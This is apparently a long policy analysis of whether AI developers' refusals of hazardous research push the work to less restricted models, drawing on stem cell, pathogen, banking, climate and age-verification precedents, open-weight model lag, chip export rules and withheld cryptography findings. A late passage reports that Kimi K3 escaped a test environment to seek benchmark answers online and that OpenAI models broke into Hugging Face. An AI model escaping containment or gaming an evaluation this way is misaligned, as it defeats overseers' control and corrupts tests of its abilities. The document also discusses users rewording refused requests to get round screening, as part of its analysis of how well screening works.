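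Research also shifted within the country. Five states, including California and Massachusetts, began funding the work in 2005 or 2006, and their output rose steeply from about 2007. Output fell in the states that never funded it. The early states already had strong laboratories and might have pulled ahead without the funding, but the timing is consistent with the funding having had an effect.

### Why the two studies disagree

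Much of the disagreement comes from timing. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2% of the papers they counted, so even if the policy had halved American output in those years, the American share for the decade would hardly have changed. Vakili and colleagues also mention an early American lag, and Furman and colleagues found a recovery, so both studies describe a slow start followed by catching up.

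The studies also used different measures. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, say that how best to measure the policy's effect is debated, and their own counts showed a steady, high American contribution. Moon and Cho report an explanation from Löser's earlier work that American performance seems to decline when stem cell research is defined as papers that cite Thomson's 1998 article, but holds up when it is defined as papers that derive or use human embryonic stem cells. A paper can cite Thomson without using these cells, so citation counts include some work that the policy did not affect. They also miss American laboratories that started new lines of research, as Furman and colleagues acknowledge.

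The treatment of joint papers does not appear to explain why the two studies' results differ. Vakili and colleagues credited a paper to every country represented among its authors, so an experiment done in Israel with one American co-author also counted as American. When Furman and colleagues repeated their analysis counting any paper with an American address as American, they still found a shortfall of 52% in 2002 and 2003.

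The result also depends on the comparison field. When Furman and colleagues used other stem cell research as the comparison instead of RNA interference, only the 36% drop in 2002 and 2003 remained statistically significant, and the later shortfall disappeared. They distrust that comparison because the policy probably affected other stem cell research too. Blocked scientists could switch to mouse or adult cells, which would make the American loss look larger than it was. The loss would look smaller if the controversy put Americans off stem cells in general.

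Vakili and colleagues' figures show the same sensitivity once the constrained countries are excluded. For every 100 papers from flexible countries, the United States had about 63 on human embryonic stem cells, 67 on other stem cells and 92 on RNA interference. American scientists were therefore only 7% behind in human embryonic stem cell research when compared with other stem cell work, but about a third behind when compared with RNA interference, which is close to the shortfall that Furman and colleagues report. This gap doesn't show in the equal 34% shares because the United States should have gained share when Germany, Japan and others fell behind.

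The early loss therefore seems real under either comparison. Whether it lasted beyond 2003 depends on which field, other stem cell research or RNA interference, better represents what would have happened without the policy.

### The work that the policy targeted

Bush's limits applied most directly to deriving new stem cell lines. Moon and Cho sorted 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 by topic and found that fewer than a tenth were about derivation. Most were about how stem cells turn into other cell types, which scientists could study with the approved lines.

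| American share of papers (%) | 1998–2001 | 2002–2005 | 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation of new lines | 25.0 | 13.9 | 27.3 |
| All human embryonic stem cell research | 22.2 | 29.7 | 30.8 |
| RNA interference | 47.4 | 39.4 | 34.4 |

The American share of derivation research nearly halved after the announcement, while the American share of the whole field rose. A field-wide average would therefore hide a large effect on the work the government had meant to discourage. Similarly, a developer might lose most of the virologists who use its models and see almost no change in its total research traffic.

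However, these percentages come from very few papers. The low point is based on five American papers in four years, and the earlier 25% on two. China's and Britain's shares of derivation research each rose by about 17 percentage points in the same period, but a handful of papers could account for those increases too.

Of the 37 American papers on deriving stem cells, 26 (70%) had a foreign co-author, compared with 37% of papers on how the cells develop and 23% of papers on RNA interference. The foreign partners in derivation research also tended to come from countries with more permissive rules than the United States. Moon and Cho conclude that American scientists worked with foreign colleagues to continue research they couldn't easily do at home. This is probably the clearest sign of displacement in the stem cell literature, but the rate is still unknown because nobody counted the projects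 that American scientists gave up.

Some of the growth abroad involved no American scientists. Vakili and colleagues cite interviewees in China, India and Brazil who described regenerative medicine as a strategic field to enter partly because the United States was holding back. Work that began for that reason counts as displaced, but a study that followed only the blocked scientists would not count it.

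Wanting to leave is also much more common than leaving. In *Follow the Money*, Russo (2005) interviewed Oliver Brüstle, a stem cell researcher in Bonn working under German rules far stricter than the American ones. Asked about moving his work to another country, he said, "I think about it every day." He was still in Bonn, but a survey of intentions might have counted him as having left.

Finally, the stem cell studies sort countries by whether they allowed the research, not whether they supervised it. Britain counts as flexible, but a national regulator must license any research there that uses human embryos. An American scientist who worked with a British partner may have moved to a place with more oversight, so some of the activity that moved did not go anywhere less careful.

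### Restrictions on pathogen research

Restrictions on pathogen research are closer to AI screening because they aim to prevent a catastrophe. The dispute is over gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger ability. The alarming cases are those that could make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease.

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It ended the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals case by case. In May 2025 an executive order barred federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, notes that the order also calls for a way to govern such research when it is not federally funded. That provision suggests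 that the drafters saw the gap the stem cell policy had left, since a ban on federal funding does not stop private donors or foreign governments from paying for the work.

Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, mapped about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 on research that made pathogens stronger or weaker. American scientists contributed to about half, so the other half came from scientists outside the reach of American funding rules. About 21% of the papers used serial passage, in which scientists grow a pathogen repeatedly in cells or animals and let it adapt. This takes no gene-editing equipment, so many laboratories could do it. These findings give some reason to think such research could move if it were restricted.

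But the map records where scientists did the work, not whether any of it moved. The American half combines more than two decades of work, so it can't show whether Americans published less during the pause or others published more. Testing this would require a comparison like that of Furman and colleagues, using similar virus research that the pause didn't cover.

A study of how many dangerous experiments moved abroad would be difficult because they are few and hard to identify. A 2026 review by Gene Godbold and colleagues, summarized in the blog post, examined 20,099 papers that used the term "gain of function". Almost three-quarters concerned human mutations and involved no microbe. Only 15 described experiments that met the federal criteria for dangerous work. With so few papers, a move abroad by two or three projects would be hard to distinguish from chance.

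Searching for the term would also miss most of the relevant work. Godbold's team found 62 papers in which scientists had moved a worrying genetic sequence into a different microbe, giving that microbe a new ability to cause disease. Only 12 used the term in the title or abstract. Experts disagree about what counts. Three biodefence professionals, each with more than 15 years of experience, assessed 22 virus papers and reached different conclusions about seven.

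These counts can help in deciding what a rule should cover, but they don't measure whether pathogen research moved, so its displacement remains a prediction. They also suggest that a broad rule would stop a lot of safe work. CSET found that experiments that strengthen pathogens often appear in the same papers as experiments that weaken them, which help in developing vaccines. It also found that scientists can't always tell in advance whether an experiment will strengthen or weaken a pathogen.

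### Measured rates in banking, climate policy and web browsing

Researchers outside science policy have measured how much of a restricted activity moved. Their subjects are further from AI, but their estimates give some idea of plausible displacement rates.

British banking allows a clean comparison because two kinds of bank operated there under different rules. Between 1998 and 2007, the UK's financial regulator set a separate capital requirement for each bank it supervised, ranging from 8% to 23% of the bank's risk-weighted assets. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses. Raising more of it is expensive, so banks tend to lend less when the requirement goes up. The British branches of foreign banks were instead supervised by regulators in their home countries, who typically required 8%.

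Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, found that when higher requirements cut lending growth at the supervised banks by one percentage point, lending growth at foreign branches serving the same industries rose by about three points. That sounds like more than full replacement, but the branches were much smaller. The average branch lent £630 million a quarter and the average supervised bank £9.5 billion. There were 173 branches and 104 supervised banks. The share of lost lending that the branches replaced is therefore roughly

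3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33.

About a third of the lending moved. Aiyar and colleagues call this a rough estimate and probably a lower bound, since companies could also have borrowed from abroad or sold bonds. In preliminary tests, they found no sign that supervised banks gained business when a competitor's requirement rose. They attribute this to the branches' lower requirements, which put them in a better position to take it. If AI works the same way, customers turned away by one strict developer will mostly go to lenient ones, even when other strict developers would have accepted them.

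Estimates of carbon leakage vary much more. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* reports forecasts from 25 modelling studies that range from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. A negative rate means that emissions elsewhere fell too, for instance because cleaner technology spread. In one model the review describes, leakage through lost competitiveness would drop from 28% to 3% if China joined Europe's effort, so one large country's participation can prevent most of this leakage.

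Estimates from real data tend to be lower than the forecasts. The OECD's *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* found a median leakage rate of about 3% across 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The average was 14%, because rates were far higher in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals. The OECD's *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* found that leakage offset about 13% of the emission cuts at cement and steel plants. Both papers cover only trade. Companies can also build their next factory elsewhere, and the review found evidence of that in Europe and China.

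In the third case, people could switch sites in seconds, which makes it the closest to AI in that respect. Since 2023, 25 American states have required adult websites to check visitors' ages with an identity document or similar proof. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking visitors from almost all of those states, while its two biggest rivals kept operating without checks. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) tracked the effects using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 people.

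Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top 25 sites, about 50 were on sites that never complied with the restrictions. Of the 50 restricted hours, 30 continued through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else. Another 10 moved to noncompliant sites, and 10 ended.

The displacement rate, r, depends on how one counts the VPN users. They got around the block and reached the same site as before, much as a researcher might reword a refused request and get an answer. If the block therefore never stopped their 30 hours, it stopped only 20 hours, of which 10 moved, and r is 50%. If using a VPN instead counts as in effect moving to a state with lighter rules, the block stopped all 50 hours, of which 40 moved, and r is 80%.

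Both methods give a net fall of 10 hours, as long as each rate is applied to its own count of stopped hours. Applying the 80% rate to the 20 hours would make the laws look much less effective than they were. The 50% figure fits better with counting a reworded AI request as one that screening failed to stop. It also separates circumvention, which a better block would reduce, from the use of sites that ignore the law, which needs a different remedy.

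| Restriction | What the rate measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| UK bank capital rules | Lost lending that foreign branches replaced | About 33% |
| Carbon pricing, forecasts | Emission cuts offset elsewhere | Mean 27% |
| Climate policy, observed | Emission cuts offset through trade | Median 3%, mean 14% |
| Age-verification laws | Stopped browsing that moved to noncompliant sites | About 50% |

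The carbon rates are closest to rk, the share of activity that moves multiplied by its relative risk. The other two are closer to r, the share alone, so they don't show whether the displaced activity was riskier or safer than what it replaced. Even if half the activity moved, displacement alone would make screening worse than no screening only if the displaced activity were more than twice as risky as what it replaced (k above 2).

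### What carries over to AI

These cases differ most obviously in speed. Visits to adult sites settled into their new pattern within about a week of the block and stayed there for the two months that Brown and colleagues studied. American stem cell research took about three years to start recovering, because laboratories had to find donors, set up separate facilities and learn to handle the new cells.

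AI research done entirely in software should move at closer to the speed of browsing, although the university group would still need a laboratory to make and test its proteins. Annual counts of papers, like those in the stem cell studies, would be too infrequent to detect such fast movement. A developer measuring its own displacement rate would have to look at the first few days after a refusal.

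Fast switching requires a close substitute, however. Users of one adult site can easily find another like it. The foreign branches could replace British lending because they already had offices, staff and customers in the country. AI research that only the best models can do may have no such substitute, since a few companies control the frontier models and much of the computing power. The rate of displacement should therefore be higher for routine work than for frontier work.

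People also seem to move to the most prominent alternatives. Brown and colleagues found that almost all the displaced browsing went to the two largest noncompliant sites, and they detected no shift to the thousands of obscure ones. If researchers behave similarly, the harm from displacement will depend mostly on the safeguards of one or two popular models. The model with the weakest safeguards would matter less for ordinary users, though someone planning an attack might seek it out.

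Institutions with more resources are better able to keep working after a restriction. The top American universities replaced federal money with donations, while less wealthy institutions recovered more slowly and less fully. Running a large open-weight model also takes money and expertise, so a strict screen might stop a small laboratory's project while a rich laboratory continues on its own servers. This would be a poor outcome if the small laboratory's work were just as safe. It might be a better one if the people developers most want to stop also lack money, though this is not true of a hostile government.

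The age-verification figures may exaggerate how easily people move, because the panel used free websites and a cheap tool for getting around blocks. They could also understate it, because the records left out private browsing and people under 18, whom the laws aimed to protect. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and technically skilled AI users might be similar.

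Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around a funding rule most often when their field is exciting, other money is available, and they disagree with the reason for the rule. The third condition suggests that mistaken refusals drive more people away than well-founded ones do. A biologist whose harmless question about enzymes is refused is likely to think the rule is foolish and look for another model. One who is refused help with an experiment that could make a virus more contagious may be just as disappointed, but has more reason to accept the refusal.

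## What less restricted developers can do with displaced work

A dangerous project that moves elsewhere may still fail there, because the new model is too weak, the computing power runs out or the new developer also refuses. The destination factor, k, is therefore easier to estimate as the product of two numbers:

**k = c × m**

Here c is the chance that someone completes the project at the destination, and m is the harm the completed project does there divided by the harm it would have done if the first developer had released it unscreened. When the first developer has already finished the research, c cannot exceed 1, so k exceeds 1 only if m does. At r = 0.3 and c = 0.5, displaced hazardous work alone would make screening worse than no screening only if m were above 6.7.

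Capability and computing power largely determine c. Controls affect both numbers, because a refusal can stop the work and monitoring can limit what the user does with it afterwards.

### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about twice as far behind as Kimi.

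Other groups measure the gap differently. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index to calculate the average gap since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an organization that estimates the longest tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model can complete half the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares performance on cybersecurity tasks. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

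| Measure | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|
| General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| General index, Amazon Ergo, December 3, 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

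Task length is the most relevant of these to automated research, which consists of long tasks. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power 4.4/5.5). When Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks half the time, an open model would have completed tasks of about seven hours at the same rate. Much of a research project can be split into tasks shorter than that.

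Mozilla also finds that the task length for open models is doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though the limits on chips and training data described below make that doubtful.

### Why the gap in research may be larger

There is reason to distrust the shorter estimates, which come from public benchmarks. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, and the resulting scores exaggerate how well a model handles new problems. Research consists of new problems, so the lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks may be the better estimate.

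Old tests also become worse at distinguishing between models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, combined four older benchmarks and scaled the scores so that the best result was 100. The open model Llama-2-70B scored 40, while the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had reached 94, almost level with GPT-4o. But OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model, whose advantage was on harder problems than those tests contained.

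A model can also be close to the frontier overall but far behind it in the field that matters. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored near Fable 5 on popular benchmarks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart. According to the news site The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain the difference. That would make sense if the stronger models refuse hacking requests and so leave few answers to copy. The Decoder also says that Kimi K3's mathematics lagged behind its overall ranking.

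Small differences in reliability add up over a long project. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 dependent steps without a mistake. At 98% per step, the chance falls to 13%. Agents that check their own work will do better, but a model that makes more mistakes will probably also miss more of them when it checks.

The gap is wider still for research that a developer withholds. The developer may have produced that research with an unreleased model, as OpenAI did with its 722 manuscripts. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Someone trying to reproduce a withheld result with Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore be using a model much more than 93 days behind the one that produced it.

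### Why the gap in research may be smaller

Repeated attempts can make up for a weaker model when a computer can check the answer, as it can with a Lean proof or a program meant to break into a system. Suppose the best model solves a problem 40% of the time and an open model solves it 15% of the time. Four attempts give the open model a 48% chance of solving it at least once. Repeated attempts help less in biology, where checking an answer may take a month in a laboratory.

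A researcher refused by the best model has to choose among weaker ones. If a biologist's question is rerouted from Fable to Opus, the biologist is choosing between Opus and a rival developer's model, so Fable's lead over that model no longer matters. For some hazardous tasks, an open-weight model may be the only one that answers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 and found it a few months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity benchmark on it.

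Some dangerous work doesn't need the best model. Browser makers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before they send the update to users. The fix shows where the flaw is, which removes much of the difficulty of building an attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. Screening that blocked this work at a leading laboratory would have delayed a determined attacker very little.

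So c is probably close to 1 for hazardous projects that open models can already do and low for those that need an unreleased frontier model, a difference that a single average would hide.

### Training data and the next open models

Moonshot and Z.ai both face obstacles to building their next models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. It released GLM-5.4 instead, a reworking of an earlier model about a quarter of that size. According to Z.ai, changes to the architecture let it perform as well as models of two to three trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter said American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5.

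When a developer's access screening blocks bulk copying of its answers, it weakens the destination, which lowers c for every project that later moves there. It also lowers b in the earlier formula, because the careless developer learns less from the careful one. Critics of displacement tend to leave out this benefit. Safeguards against dangerous questions don't provide it, however, since sending a biologist's enzyme question to Opus, for example, does not slow Z.ai.

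Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses access to overseas computing power, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

### Computing power for many agents

A shortage of chips hardly affects someone who asks a model one question. Suppose an Nvidia H100, the chip analysts use as a standard unit, produces 1,000 tokens a second while serving many users, though the real rate depends heavily on the model. A 5,000-token answer would then use five seconds of one chip's capacity.

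OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort produced about 300 billion tokens. Generating that many in the 88 hours of the search would take about 950 H100s at the same assumed rate. A university department with one eight-chip server would need 14 months. A weaker model that needed four times as many attempts would need four times as many chips or four times as long. AI research takes even more computing power, because the agents' experiments include training other models.

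Running a model also requires enough memory to hold its weights. Compressed to four bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up about 380 gigabytes, which fits on one eight-chip H100 server. Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes at the same compression and need three such servers. Anyone can download these weights, but most people would have to rent machines to run them.

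China has far less computing power for AI than the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of Horinger, a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

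On the rough assumption above, Horinger could still run about 85 efforts the size of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search at once, and Colossus 2 could run about 1,200. A government that badly wanted one result could therefore find enough chips. But it would struggle to copy OpenAI's approach of trying thousands of problems to see which ones can be solved, and every chip it used for this would be unavailable to Chinese companies that also want chips.

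But one site is a poor measure of a country. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, a much smaller difference. The gap in computing power is wider than the gap in electricity because American chips do more with each watt. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is a large part of the reason. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei cannot yet make enough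 chips for its home market.

Running finished models on Chinese chips is easier than training new ones. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. Displaced research mostly needs already-trained models, so it is less exposed to the shortage than Moonshot's next release is.

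### The US rule on renting chips

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls.

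According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or about 1% of Horinger's capacity. Linked data centres count together, so a company cannot avoid the rule by spreading its work across them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

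The rule also requires licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that someone there will pass them on. Many American companies operating in those countries are exempt.

The Navier–Stokes example would need 950 H100s, which is above a threshold of 760. The rule could so slow a Chinese company that wanted to run that kind of project overseas, but the company could still ask a model thousands of ordinary questions.

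But the rule depends on who rents the chips, not whose model runs on them. If Anthropic refuses to help an American or European university, the university can still rent Nvidia chips and run Kimi on them. For these researchers, the rule lowers c only in the long run, by making future Chinese models arrive later or perform worse.

### Safeguards at Chinese laboratories

The displacement argument depends on controls being weaker where the work moves. The tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 support this, at least for refusals. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped the two institutes with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without refusing.

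Moonshot was more cautious with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed its model getting steadily better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

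The company then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained on the full data succeeded on 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the released version succeeded on 81%. The previous model scored 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

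The cut prevented about one in ten of the full version's successes, but the released model still succeeded about two and a half times as often as Kimi K3. Moonshot also measured a success rate of 85.7% for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, so a user could recover about half of the lost successes by switching to that model. One developer's restraint reduces k very little unless other developers do the same.

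Moonshot justified its decision by saying that it did not want open weights to advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This rule sets no fixed limit on capability, so if closed models get much better at hacking in 2027, Moonshot could release a much more dangerous open model without breaking it.

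These choices are part of a wider debate in China over how open releases should be. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted Kimi K3 in July for its size and openness. By October, Moonshot was defending openness while limiting what it released. It argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, but that capability should spread gradually. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the change to growing fears about AI-powered cyberattacks. Constantin notes that Moonshot was also under pressure from Washington, which had accused it of using banned chips. Either could have influenced the company. If it adopted the safeguard because of foreign pressure, it may drop the safeguard when that pressure ends.

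Containment is weak for both Chinese and American models. Constantin recounts that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online. OpenAI's models had done much the same in July, when they broke into Hugging Face. Agents doing displaced research can therefore cause accidents that a finished paper could not, but so can agents at the developer where the work began.

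### After the weights are public

A developer that hosts its own model can respond when someone discovers a problem. Anthropic, for example, re-released Fable in July with a new classifier aimed at one reported technique. A developer can't add a classifier to copies of a model on other people's machines, and if it releases a safer version, users can keep the old one. The Next Web notes that any filters Z.ai puts on its own service don't protect those copies.

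Licences do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3. A company with lawyers will probably comply, but a criminal gang has no reason to, and Moonshot would have no logs showing that the gang had used the model.

Only controls that change the model before its release still work after someone downloads it. AISI considers selecting the training data and auditing with full access to the model to be two of the most important techniques. Removing dangerous material from the training data should last longer than teaching the model to refuse, because a user has to supply the missing knowledge rather than just switch off its refusals. Moonshot's results show that this approach is limited for hacking, which a model partly learns from ordinary programming. It may work better for biology,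 where the dangerous knowledge is more specialized.

An audit also has to happen early enough to affect the release decision. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. This gave the British and American institutes a short time to test the model while Moonshot could still change its plans. They found that the safeguards didn't block hacking requests, and Moonshot published the weights anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes making such tests decisive by having a risk assessment determine which of several levels of openness each model gets.

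AISI's work also suggests that open weights matter most just after a large jump in capability. AISI argues that openly releasing models with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders with access to the best systems have some time to prepare before others have the same abilities without the same safeguards, and that time is most valuable just after a large jump. AISI observed one in April 2026, when the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking it had seen.

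If open models remained four to seven months behind, they would have reached the same level between August and November. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so defenders have lost two or three months to prepare. Moonshot's policy of staying at least three months behind closed models would guarantee defenders less time than the gap AISI measured. The Decoder adds that open models are much cheaper to run, so more people can use a dangerous ability once open models have it.

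Withholding a particular result achieves the most before a capable open model is available. After that, the first developer can still refuse a hazardous request, but the requester can use the open model instead, and that model will remain available whatever the developer or its government does.

### Where the destination factor is high or low

The figures below are invented, but they show how widely k could vary. They apply to a hazardous project for a single customer, where the first developer could instead have handed over the result and kept monitoring the customer's later requests.

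| Destination | Chance of completion (c) | Relative harm (m) | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted open weights, project within the model's ability | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Self-hosted open weights, project at the frontier | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Rival frontier laboratory | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| State programme | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

For self-hosted models, m is above 1 because nobody can watch what the customer does next. Whether k is above 1 then depends on whether the model can do the work and the customer can afford the chips. Both are probably true for a criminal who wants an attack based on a published security fix, but probably not for a small group trying to repeat a search by thousands of agents. The first row will cover more projects each time a better open model appears. But m could be below 1 for research that the first developer would have published, since a self-hosting user might keep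 the result private.

A rival frontier laboratory has the most capable models, but it can refuse the customer or intervene later, so k is likely to be below 1 unless the rival has neglected the relevant field. Since a rival may be strict about biology and lax about cybersecurity, each field needs its own estimate of k.

A state programme can be the most dangerous destination for displaced work because it has specialists, laboratories and enough chips to concentrate on a few projects. It can also turn a method into a working weapon in secret, whereas publication would warn defenders. But a government that wants a weapon will often pursue it whether or not an American company refuses to do the work, so k may be high while r is close to zero.

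Even at the high values in the table, screening leads to more direct harm than releasing everything only if most of the hazardous work it stops moves to less restricted developers. The share that moves would have to exceed 80% with k at 1.2, or 70% with k at 1.4. Such rates are implausible for researchers in general but conceivable for a small group of determined attackers who already know how to run an open model.

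## How long a withheld finding stays out of others' hands

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found hazardous results in cryptography using their own models and withheld them. This is the closest known case to output screening of automated research. No customer had asked for the work, so nobody had a blocked project to take elsewhere. But someone else could still find the same results independently, and the sooner that happens, the less withholding achieves.

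### What Anthropic published in July

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had found. The first weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which browsers use to check that a website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, for signature methods meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this attack, which Mythos found, developed and checked in about 60 hours.

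The attack effectively halves the length of HAWK's secret key. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break.

The second attack concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles data in ten or more rounds, and cryptographers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos sped up the best attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The faster attack is still impractical, because the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt an impossibly large number of messages that the attacker has chosen.

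Neither result affected any system in use. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It then published papers on both attacks, working code for HAWK, and a record of the model's reasoning about AES. In the post, Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw that attackers could use immediately, and said it thought academia, government and industry would have to help answer.

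### What the laboratories held back

The question became more pressing about three months later, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on December 5 that researchers at each company, working separately and testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure. The mathematics itself is at fault, so engineers can't solve the problem by correcting a programming error. The companies said that the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

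Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models so that the models don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

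The statement doesn't name the algorithm, but AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) identifies it as elliptic curve cryptography, a common way to protect data online. The article summarizes a New York Times report based on unnamed sources. By that account, Anthropic found a flaw in October and OpenAI largely reproduced the finding in November.

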